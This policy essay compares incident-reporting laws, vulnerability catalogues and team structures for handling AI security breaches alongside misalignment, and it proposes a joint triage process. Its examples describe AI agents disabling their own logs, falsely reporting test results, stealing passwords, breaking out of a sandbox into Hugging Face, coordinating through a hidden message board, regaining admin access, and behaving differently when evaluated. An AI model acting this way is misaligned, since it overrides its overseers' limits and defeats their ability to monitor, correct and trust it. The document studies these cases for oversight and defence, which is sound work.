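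The start date of this duty is confusing because the Digital Omnibus left Article 73's own date at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, a set of amendments from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

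Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it is formally in force but probably has no practical effect before those dates. This is not explicit in the amendments. Most systems already on the market by then will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

The amendments also change who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it will report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. The same applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a recruitment firm that builds its own screening system on another company's model will report to a national authority. Two firms could therefore see the same model misbehave in the same way and report it to different offices.

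The AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The exemption shouldn't cover a commercial developer's next product, but it may cover an experimental model that misbehaves in a university laboratory.

### CVE and CWE

Security professionals keep their own lists of vulnerabilities, which are older than any of these laws. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed one a number so that everyone can tell which one they are discussing. Software vendors assign many of the numbers themselves.

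CVE's rules use the usual definition of a vulnerability, an exploitable weakness, but also describe it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of security policy. A behaviour that has no effect on security shouldn't get a CVE number.

Flaws in AI products can qualify for a CVE record. In June 2025, Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider make the company's Copilot assistant leak a user's data by sending an email. The attacker, the product and the loss of confidentiality were all easy to identify, and Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own servers.

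The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, and a CVE record usually names the type behind a particular vulnerability. In 2024, CWE gained entries for failing to control outside text that enters a language model's prompt and for failing to check what a generative model produces. Both describe mistakes in the software around the model, which a programmer could correct without retraining the model.

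A misaligned model could qualify for a CVE number if somebody could exploit its behaviour. For example, a customer-service model might have learned in training to tell customers whatever they ask, including other people's addresses, because they gave it higher ratings when it did. An attacker could use that behaviour to collect addresses, so it is a vulnerability as well as an alignment failure. The programmer's agent that lied about its tests is a much weaker candidate, because the lie would not help an attacker.

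CVE could widen its definition of a vulnerability to cover breaches of safety policy, as Longpre and colleagues do with "flaw". The wider definition works for a reporting form, but it would probably make CVE less useful to system administrators, who use the list to decide what to patch. An entry about a model that sometimes lies would give them no patch to install.

### Rogue agents and CERT/CC

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security, comes closer to recognising alignment failures. The last entry in its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for AI agents is "Rogue Agents", meaning agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully or deceptively. An attack may have caused the departure, but the entry is about how the agent behaves afterwards. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent told to cut cloud costs deletes the backups.

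The definition describes rogue agents as malicious or compromised, which poorly fits an agent that was only trying to save money. But the example makes clear that security staff should prepare for such an agent. The list is advice for people who build and protect agents, so it doesn't require anyone to report anything or provide a place to send reports.

Reports of flaws that affect several vendors often go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It contacts the vendors, helps them agree on a fix and normally makes the flaw public after 45 days. Its staff have argued that AI systems are software and that this process can be adapted to them. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked against several companies' chatbots, so it interprets "vulnerability" fairly broadly.

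A fixed publication date is a useful way to press a slow vendor to fix a faulty permission check. It is harder to apply to a model's tendency, which the vendor may still be trying to train out a year later, although customers would benefit from knowing about it in the meantime.

Longpre and colleagues' survey of reporting systems lists CERT/CC as accepting vulnerabilities in any company's products, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as accepting security incidents. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, accepts AI incidents of all kinds, but its form has 53 fields. Several public databases of AI incidents also accept hazards, so someone can report a problem before it hurts anyone. These databases can publish a report but can't make the developer investigate it.

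Longpre and colleagues propose a single form, FLARE-AI, which CERT/CC helped develop. Reporters indicate near the start what kind of problem they have found, and one report can go to several organisations, so they don't have to work out which definition applies.

### One disabled log

Suppose a large AI developer asks one of its own frontier models to recalculate sales forecasts. The model copies last month's figures, then switches off the log that would have recorded the copying. An engineer notices the gap in the log the next morning, before anyone has used the forecasts. Nobody has lost anything, and there was no attacker.

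Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, this is already an incident because the model broke a policy. To count in California, it would have to be a critical safety incident. The model used a deceptive technique to defeat its developer's monitoring, and it did so in ordinary work, so the exclusion for tests doesn't apply. It would still have to be established that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

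The argument for reporting is that SB 53 lists evading the developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe, and a model that disables oversight for a trivial reason may also do it for a serious one. But the law is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and a single set of copied forecasts is far from either. A company could reasonably decide not to report one episode, but that decision would be harder to defend if the company found 200 more in its records, or if the model was also good at breaking into computers.

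California might learn about the log even without an incident report. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Their published safety frameworks must also explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The disabled log isn't a serious incident under the EU code, unless it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which would be a stretch. It might be a near miss, which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. That would be more plausible if the log had been protecting the model's weights.

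Another requirement in the code could cover the episode. Before releasing a model, a company must explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable and what would undermine that explanation. It must update the explanation if something materially undermines it, such as a near miss or a change in the model's tendencies. If the company had relied on its logs to reveal misbehaviour, a model that switched them off would directly undermine the explanation. The company would have a "reasonable" time to complete the update, then five business days to give it to the AI Office. If the model is unreleased, the company may not have written an explanation yet, in which case it would include the episode in the first version.

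| Rule or catalogue | Does it require a report? | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same test, from 1 January 2027 | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Probably no incident report; possibly an updated risk report | AI Office, five business days after the company confirms the update |
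| Article 73 | No; forecasting isn't a high-risk use, and there was no listed harm | None |
| CVE and CWE | No; a faulty permission might qualify for an entry, but the model's tendency wouldn't | None |
| OWASP | No, although "Rogue Agents" describes the behaviour well | None |
| CERT/CC | No; it might accept a voluntary report of a faulty permission in a product | None |

Nothing here clearly requires the developer to tell anyone about the episode promptly, but the developer might still publish it under a voluntary system such as OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment.

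Under CVE and CWE, the flaw would be the permission that let the agent switch off its own log. If the developer sold software that was supposed to prevent this, it could publish a CVE record for the failure and classify the mistake under CWE, and customers could then install a fix. But the record wouldn't cover the model's tendency to switch the log off, and the same model might be able to hide its work in a different way in another product.

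### The White House Accord

US federal policy may add another set of rules. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

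It is too early to know whether those standards will cover model misbehaviour as well as security. "Internal controls" could mean rules about who may open the files that hold a model's weights, or about what staff must do when a model disables a log. The promised "safety teams" are also ambiguous, because "safety" has many meanings. The wording will matter because auditors generally check the items listed in a standard, so they could pass a company that has excellent access controls but nobody responsible for deceptive models.

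The standards could also affect state reporting. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident rules, if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A federal standard that covered only cyberattacks would be hard to call equivalent, because both states' laws name deception.

### What a legal category changes inside a company

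A shared category forces a company to combine some information from its security and alignment staff. To decide whether the disabled log qualifies in California, the company has to know what the model did to the monitoring system and how dangerous the underlying tendency could be. A security engineer can usually establish what happened to the log, but would need help from someone who studies the model's behaviour to judge the risk. New York's 72-hour deadline leaves little time to find that person.

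The laws also require some formal organisation. Large developers in California must publish and follow procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The EU code goes further, asking companies to make specific executives responsible for managing risks and the response to serious incidents. Another executive, who doesn't run research or product development, should monitor that work. Companies must also give these people enough staff, computing and access to information.

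None of this requires a shared inbox or a joint team. A company could let its security and alignment staff work separately and have its lawyers collect an account from each once an incident looked serious. That might meet every deadline, but it wouldn't have helped with the message board in Artifactory, because the people who saw it in late May would have needed a reason to pass it on before it met any legal definition.

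Reporting duties can even discourage companies from investigating, since a company that doesn't look into a gap in a log is less likely to find something it must report. To reduce this problem, California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code, companies should also look for incidents in outside sources such as research papers and social media, and tell users and other outsiders where to report them. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state, although officials are required to review only the reports from developers.

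## Should one team or two handle these failures?

The new laws let companies organise their staff as they like. A company can keep its security and alignment teams separate, require separate teams to exchange certain information, or put both teams under the same leadership.

Suppose an AI agent is learning to solve programming tasks. It finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to log in to another server, and copies the answers. A security tool reports an unfamiliar login.

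| Structure | What happens to the alert | What happens to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams with a clear boundary | Security cancels the password and closes the case | It continues unless the alignment team notices something odd in the agent's scores |
| Two teams with a required interface | Security cancels the password and has to tell the alignment team | It continues until the alignment team has read the report and asked for a pause |
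| One command | One person calls in staff from both fields | That person can pause it immediately |

### Two teams with a clear boundary

Security and alignment staff are often trying to measure different things. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, contrast safety work, which usually tries to reduce average harm, with security work, which tries to limit the worst that an attacker could do. They count alignment, including reward hacking, as part of safety. If *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the harm that a model with settings *θ* does when it receives input *x*, the two aims are roughly

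safety: choose *θ* to minimise the average of *L*(*θ*, *x*) over ordinary inputs

security: choose *θ* to minimise the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x*) over inputs an attacker could send

For example, an odd phrase might make an agent delete files, and customers might type it by accident in one request out of a million. With five million requests a day, this causes about five deletions daily. An attacker who knows the phrase can send it 1,000 times and cause 1,000 deletions.

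A simple filter might catch nine in ten of the accidents, cutting them to one every two days, but the attacker could get past it by adding a space to the phrase. A safety engineer would be glad to have this filter, while a security engineer might call it broken. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with attackers may neglect such simple measures, and that one preoccupied with accidents may overlook the attacker.

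Security flaws and alignment failures also need different repairs. An administrator can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but a model's habit of looking for answers takes much longer to change. After a long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused access to it and then worked on its alignment, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The team that installs patches is not the right one to do that alignment work.

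A merged team would nearly always respond to a breach in progress before studying why models misbehave. Suppose eight people do both kinds of work, giving the team 40 working days a week, and each breach takes 12 of those days. Two breaches in a week leave 16 days for the research. Three leave only 4, so a 50% rise in breaches cuts the research time by 75%. A manager could reserve three or four people for research, but they would then effectively be a separate team.

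Secrecy is another reason to keep the teams apart. Security staff usually keep a weakness secret until someone has fixed it, but alignment researchers often want to publish, because other developers' models may have learned the same behavior. Qi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in nuclear cooperation. The United States found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because sharing the latter could have exposed weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators had to explain the difference, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both safety and security.

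This argument is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in before it acknowledged the wiki episode, although the break-in was more obviously a security matter. Publishing research on a model's behaviour can also do harm. Lin and colleagues point out that transparency intended to improve safety may reveal weaknesses to attackers.

Having two teams might also keep security staff from treating every odd output as an attack. But it can't help much if security gets the first alert anyway, as it did when ROME's cryptocurrency mining set off Alibaba Cloud's firewall.

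### One team or one command

In his 2016 essay "Security and AI alignment", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and that the reverse is also true. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes his two reasons: an AI system's code, hardware and rewards must remain stable when adversaries interfere with them, and if an advanced AI could fail badly by itself, an adversary will probably engineer that failure first.

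Christiano also posted a short version, *Control and security*, on a forum for alignment researchers, where readers raised several objections. One commenter imagined an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders don't know the password, so they would have trouble triggering the failure, and no attacker would expose the problem before the AI failed. This is a good reason not to rely on attackers to reveal a model's faults, but a weaker argument against involving security staff, who already deal with employees who know things outsiders don't.

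Another commenter doubted that working out in detail what people value has much to do with security. Christiano replied that if a gap between an AI's values and people's causes trouble, it will most likely do so in a situation that an adversary has set up. But he agreed that this doesn't closely resemble the security problems of the time.

Another dispute was over how far security methods could go. A team can look for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them, but that may not work if the attacker is smarter than the team. Christiano hoped repeated training could make harmful inputs steadily harder to find, but conceded there was no solution yet. Merging the teams wouldn't solve this, because neither has a method that works against a much more capable opponent.

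The Hugging Face break-in supports part of Christiano's case because it was both an alignment problem and a security problem. But nobody engineered it, so it is a poor fit for the prediction about adversaries.

Attackers can exploit tendencies that a model has already learned. Lin and colleagues give the example of an overly trusting model, which is easier to manipulate through prompt injection. A security team can block each attack as it appears, but attackers will keep finding new wording until someone changes the model. Chang and colleagues at Cisco add that attackers often combine methods, for instance by getting past a content filter and stealing training data at the same time. If the filter report goes to one team and the data report to another, neither may notice that the same person did both.

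A model may also exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that developers use to train it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 article from the research group FAR.AI, warns that exploitable systems will cause many alignment proposals to fail. For example, developers often train one model with scores from another. If an attacker could fool the scoring model, the model in training might learn to fool it too.

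The two teams also need much of the same evidence. SecurityBrief New Zealand (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its staff use looks for both breaches of security rules and conduct the user didn't intend. In the example of the stolen password, the login record shows where the agent went, and the agent's reasoning may show why. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper published after the Hugging Face break-in, applies lessons from security incidents involving agents to alignment and monitoring as well as security.

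The worries about crowding out and lost expertise apply mostly to a full merger, in which both groups share one manager and one list of work. They are much less serious if one person leads both groups only during incidents. The specialists would keep their own jobs and managers, but the incident leader could call on both groups, pause a run and decide when to restart it. That person would probably have trained in only one of the fields and would need advice from specialists in the other.

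### Two teams with a required interface

Even people who distinguish sharply between the fields want them to work together. Lin and colleagues sort problems by intent, yet they recommend integrated incident response, teams with mixed expertise, and monitoring for both dangerous anomalies and signs of a break-in. Christiano concluded that it would help if researchers in each field better understood the other's goals and priorities, which requires much less than a merger. Similarly, under IEC TR 63069, factories keep separate safety and security analyses and exchange the results.

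An interface like this takes fairly little work. The security engineer who cancels the agent's password doesn't need to learn how reinforcement learning works, and only has to send the login record to someone who already knows.

The teams should share proposed repairs as well as reports, because a repair can make the other team's problem worse. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on them, can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Lin and colleagues warn that a safety fix may create a new way to bypass defences against prompt injection. In the password example, alignment researchers might want to keep complete transcripts of the agent's work, but those transcripts would contain the stolen password.

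An interface between the teams can also prevent misunderstandings about what a measure achieves. Qi and colleagues discuss watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as made by AI. Watermarks can help ordinary readers, but policymakers may also expect them to stop a determined attacker, who can remove them. A similar misunderstanding can occur inside a company when one team calls a model "safe" and the other assumes this means safe against attacks.

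The main weakness is that people have to know what to pass on. OpenAI's security responders found the message board on 27 June but didn't recognise its importance, so telling them to report "possible misalignment" probably wouldn't have helped. Telling them to report any contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated might have worked, because they wouldn't have needed to diagnose the cause.

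Companies can also bring in outside experts. In December 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of experienced security practitioners who would work closely with its teams. Such a group could help staff recognise what matters, but occasional advisers won't be available to respond to alerts outside working hours.

### Early diagnosis and specialist skill

A clear boundary between the teams works only if someone can tell early which team should handle a failure. The replications of agent incidents suggest that people can often tell whether an attacker was involved, but have more trouble identifying the underlying cause. This favours security leading when there is an attacker, but it doesn't justify leaving alignment staff out, because an attack can succeed partly through a bad tendency in the model.

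People can disagree even about whether a failure involved an attacker. Qi and colleagues point out that casual users sometimes give a model hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users got to post offensive messages in 2016. Calling all those users attackers seems too strong, but Microsoft couldn't treat what they did as ordinary use.

There is less evidence about whether specialists lose their skills in a merged team. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. They take this as a sign that security gets pushed aside when people discuss the two together. But a word count is a crude measure, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", and it doesn't show how Meta organises its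 staff.

A merged AI team could neglect one of its subjects unless its instructions named both. Something similar happened with medical devices. US quality rules already required manufacturers to manage risks, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. A general duty to manage risk evidently wasn't enough to make companies pay attention to attackers.

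But the FDA's solution was an explicit requirement, which a company could impose on one team or two. The Japanese industrial suppliers had a more basic problem, because hardly anyone they employed understood both safety and security. Merging a safety team with a security team might help the specialists learn from each other, but it wouldn't immediately produce anyone who could do both jobs.

### Incentives

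The cause of a failure can affect how much a company has to pay. Qi and colleagues explain that a US company might be liable if it had no safeguards and its model caused harm. If it followed best practice and a user broke through its safeguards, a court might find it not liable. The law is unsettled, but a company could have a financial reason to attribute a failure to an attacker.

Staff within a company face similar pressures, because a break-in embarrasses the security staff and a model that cheats embarrasses the people who trained it. Two teams may each try to pass the problem to the other, but each can also challenge the other's explanation. A single team has nobody to challenge it, which is particularly worrying if its manager also runs research and wants to release the model. The EU code of practice reduces that danger because it calls for an executive outside research and product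 development to monitor how the company manages its risks.

Too little information is public to tell how often these pressures change a diagnosis. xAI and Amazon both attributed their failures mostly to causes other than their models, but those explanations may have been correct.

Whoever investigates also needs the power to act on what they find. An alignment researcher may conclude that the agent with the stolen password will try something similar tomorrow, but this achieves little if the only person who can stop the run is a head of training worried about a deadline. If every researcher could stop a run, though, false alarms could waste a lot of expensive computing. A reasonable compromise is to give that power to a single incident commander who isn't responsible for the deadline.

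### How OpenAI divides responsibility

Google and Anthropic ask outsiders to report security flaws and problems with model behaviour through different channels, but those instructions don't show who investigates or who can stop a model. OpenAI's governance documents give more detail.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to two response plans, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI also has separate heads of Safety Systems, Preparedness (which deals with severe risks from its models) and information security. Any of the three can propose changes to the framework, and important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees both AI safety and cybersecurity.

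The AI safety plan can take in reports from automatic monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press, a much wider range of sources than the company's bounties provide. However, the framework has no rule for deciding which plan applies to an incident that fits both.

The framework's "insider threats" category includes both employee screening and the sandboxes that contain models. Its "loss of control" category, one of the risks that its safety evaluations cover, includes models that evade their developer's controls. An agent that escapes its sandbox belongs in both categories, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the company published the framework. The escalation protocol that OpenAI is adding to its safety plan should help, because it will specify which teams must take part in a response.

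OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require measures up to halting a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The group cites court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee has used this authority to delay releases. OpenAI also withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

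Control over releases doesn't help much when a model misbehaves during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

OpenAI has since intervened earlier in development. In an August statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company had slowed some training to strengthen security and monitoring. He said it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The decision to train thus depended on both security and alignment, so an assurance from only one team would not have been enough.

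OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, would make this a regular practice. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents in a single document. In November, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

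A company can use such reviews to combine what its security and alignment teams know without merging the teams. But the reviews happen at set points, so someone also needs the authority to stop a run that goes wrong between reviews.

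## What would a joint triage process require?

Security and alignment staff can triage reports together without having the same manager. They need one place to receive reports, a shared record of each case, and firm rules about who notifies whom and who can stop a model. Most of these already exist somewhere, though several are only prototypes or outlines.

| Step | What exists | What a company would have to add |
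|---|---|---|
| One intake | FLARE-AI, a trial form for outsiders; an OpenAI plan that takes reports from monitors, staff and users | A question about what the model did by itself |
| A few required facts | FLARE-AI's six required fields | The tools an agent could use, and where its logs are |
| A provisional label | An "unknown" option in FLARE-AI, but only for the model | "Unknown" and "more than one" as causes |
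| Copies of the evidence | Ordinary practice in security teams | Transcripts, messages between agents, and the model itself |
| Compulsory calls between teams | The triggers in OpenAI's escalation protocol, in outline | A list of plain events, in both directions |
| A severity scale | OpenAI's score of 0 to 7 for misbehaviour in chats | One scale for harm, reach and recurrence |
| Owners who can stop a run | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Approval from both fields before a restart |
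| Rules on disclosure | OpenAI's voluntary framework; legal deadlines | A deadline that runs from the first sighting |

### One form for every kind of flaw

The idea of a single route predates the incidents of 2026. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the software industry's practice of telling a vendor about a vulnerability privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. It widens what people can report by defining a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so a reporter doesn't have to show an attacker or a loss of data.

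The reporter sends sample inputs and the outputs that the model shouldn't have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the complaint, then compares the behaviour with the model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and known limits.

This would suit the programmer whose agent claimed to have run 214 tests, provided the card included a promise that the agent would report its work accurately. But the vendor writes the card, and Cattell and colleagues let vendors exclude known problems that they don't expect to fix within a year. A vendor could make "may misreport its own actions" one of those exclusions. Such an exclusion makes sense for an old weakness that every customer knows about, but it would be a bad way to handle deception.

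FLARE-AI is closer to something a company could adopt. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI ran two of them, Anthropic and Google ran one each, and security agencies, incident databases and similar bodies ran the rest. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and the number of required answers ranged from four to 20. Recipients said they needed to know whether a problem was already public, but only Google's and CERT/CC's forms included that question.

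The researchers consulted their 49 experts, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics, between June and August 2025. Some security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, with later questions depending on earlier answers. This was a compromise between people who send reports, who wanted a short form, and those who receive them, who wanted a thorough one.

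The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure?
- "Could this flaw be used by someone with bad intent?"
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? Merely possessing such material can be a crime, so a "yes" ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

The answers on harm and bad intent sort everything else into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. The reporter can download it or send it simultaneously to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The property company whose agent leaked the arrears list could therefore tell both the firm that sold it the agent and the developer of the underlying model. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the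 report.

Nobody yet knows whether the form increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination, and Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future research. The early trials helped the design by revealing confusing terms and missing options, but they don't show that any company fixed a model sooner.

### The question about bad intent

The question on intent concerns what somebody could do with a flaw, so the reporter can answer it without knowing whether an attacker was actually involved. But it gives odd results when a model misbehaves and nobody malicious is involved.

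The arrears list leak has done harm, and someone with bad intent could exploit an agent that answers awkward questions with confidential files. These two "yes" answers would make the leak a security incident, and the property manager would then be asked about the attacker's resources and objectives. There was no attacker, so the manager would have to leave those answers blank or make them up.

The false test result from the programmer's agent probably gets two "no" answers, because nobody has installed the program yet and a criminal would gain little from the lie, which would make it a hazard. The case of the AI system that skipped a safety check in ordinary tasks but never in tasks that looked like an evaluation is also a hazard, although it is perhaps the most worrying of the three. The property company's agent and the programmer's agent both gave a false account of their work, but their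 cases fall into different categories because the flaw in the property company's agent is more useful to a thief.

This wouldn't matter much if all four categories reached the same people. But Longpre and colleagues list security, privacy, safeguards and user support as the internal destinations for automatic routing, and their list doesn't include an alignment team.

Adding one question to the report form, with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as the possible answers, would largely solve the problem: "Did the system do something nobody asked for, or give a false account of what it did?" Reporters can often answer this from what they saw, without a theory of how training caused the behavior. If they answer "yes", alignment staff would get a copy of the report, whatever the other answers were.

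The extra question would also bring in many honest mistakes, such as the email to the wrong Mr Hale. That is acceptable at intake, but someone has to sort them out later, which costs money.

### Problems that nobody reports

A reporting form doesn't help if the people affected don't notice the problem or don't bother to report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such cases in past ChatGPT conversations, using only those from people whose settings allow it.

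AI models acting as judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. Nobody has to specify the kind of failure in advance. Finally, AI models group similar cases to find patterns.

In one conversation, ChatGPT said it would work in the background and gave delivery times, but several hours later it said it couldn't do the job. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. A support desk might have recorded either case as a poor answer.

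Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A worsening mood is only a modest clue, because if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the conversations with a worsening mood would. Finding violations therefore still depends mainly on the judges.

The method is also better at finding failures that annoy people than failures that fool them. The programmer who believed that all 214 tests had passed would have left the conversation happy. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems users didn't seem to have noticed, but the search still begins with an unhappy user. Agents in internal tests have no users, so a company needs monitors for them and should put the monitors' alerts into the same queue as all other reports.

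### What to record and what to save

Most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the details to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need more detail. The same Claude model, for example, can run in different modes, on Anthropic's website, through its API, or inside another company's product.

Five facts about the system would cover most cases: the model, its version, how the person accessed it, which tools and permissions it had, and where the logs are. An outsider may know only two of these. A session number would let the developer look up much of the rest, so the form should make that number easy to find and copy. Staff should fill in missing facts and never reject a report for lacking them.

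The person receiving the report then gives it a provisional label, such as an attack, a software fault, a mistake or goal-directed misbehaviour. Another label should cover systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, as under SOTIF. "Unknown" and "more than one" must also be allowed. The reruns by Wang and colleagues showed that harmful agent sessions often have several causes.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's incident plan follows roughly this order, with response teams assessing the root cause, scope and impact after a report comes in. A report labelled "unknown" needs a named owner and a review date, perhaps five working days away. Otherwise teams will use the label to put off difficult reports.

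Staff need to preserve evidence before they repair anything, because a repair may destroy it. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory could have done so if staff hadn't first preserved the old storage. A team investigating a model also needs transcripts of the model's actions and reasoning, any messages between agents, the model's instructions, and a copy of the exact version that misbehaved. The team can't rely on the reasoning alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

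If harm is ongoing, staff should cut off the agent's access first and copy the evidence immediately afterwards. They must store the copy where agents can't reach it. OpenAI found that on 19 July agents running a different model recovered key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. They used these to make themselves administrators again.

Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the evidence after the repair and rerunning the samples periodically, because a problem that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next. This takes little effort and helps detect the return of a tendency such as lying about tests, which no patch permanently removes.

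### When one team has to call the other

A compulsory call should depend on something that a person can see on a screen without diagnosing the cause.

| What someone sees | Who must call whom |
|---|---|
| Agents that should be isolated exchange messages | Security calls alignment |
| An agent uses a password that nobody gave it | Security calls alignment |
| An intrusion comes from one of the company's own models | Security calls alignment |
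| A model switches off, edits or fakes a log | Whoever notices calls the other team |
| A model's reasoning mentions getting into a system outside its task | Alignment calls security |
| A model raises its score by reading files it shouldn't have been able to open | Alignment calls security |

OpenAI's published examples of triggers are similar but more general, and include attempts to get around boundaries. That wording is hard to apply to a hacking test, where the agent's job is to get around boundaries. A better trigger would be any action against a system other than the assigned target, because the responder would only have to compare that system's address with the target's.

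Someone must also be available to answer the call. If security staff are on duty at weekends and alignment staff aren't, a call to the alignment team on Saturday will go to voicemail, and the two teams won't meet until Monday.

### How serious is it?

Security teams usually rate a problem by its possible damage and by how easily someone could exploit it. Ease of exploitation means little when there is no attacker, but teams can still rate the problem by how much harm it does, how widely it reaches and how often it recurs.

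| Score | Harm | Reach | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None so far | One session | Seen once, and reruns don't repeat it |
| 1 | Wasted time | One customer | Occasional in reruns |
| 2 | Lost data, money or privacy | Many customers, or a shared internal system | Frequent in reruns |
| 3 | Injury, or serious damage that nobody can undo | Every user of the model, or outsiders | Seen in unrelated tasks, or back after a repair |

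Triage should keep the three scores separate, because a total wouldn't show whether containment or investigation is more urgent. It should use harm to decide how quickly to contain the problem, and reach and recurrence to decide how quickly to investigate the model. If an agent has deleted one customer's records and reruns don't repeat the deletion, the incident scores 2 for harm, 1 for reach and 0 for recurrence. Someone should restrict that agent today, but a study of the model can wait for more evidence.

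The agents' notes in Artifactory would have scored 0, 2 and 3 in late May, since they had harmed nobody but had appeared on a shared service during unrelated tasks. A scale based on harm alone would have ranked them last. On this scale, containing the damage is not urgent, but an alignment researcher should look at the model straight away.

Longpre and colleagues separate severity for an individual from severity for society for much the same reason. Their experts pointed out that flattery may do little harm to one person but a great deal of harm across millions. Cattell and colleagues describe a range from failures a developer can't accept even once to errors that matter only when added up over billions of examples. People expect a spam filter to miss an occasional email, but a reliable way of getting past the filter deserves a report.

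Staff will disagree about individual scores. AI judges could at least give a first rating, as they do for ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan found that more capable judges came closer to human experts' ratings.

### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

Every open case needs one named owner, even if its cause is unknown. The owner, or whoever is covering for them, must be able to pause the model without first finding a director to approve it.

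OpenAI already has part of a joint triage process. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the worst alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm before they have to pause the agent, so the agent could keep running for about an hour after detection. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

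Whoever gives the order also needs to know where the model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Six days later they found another version that was still in light use.

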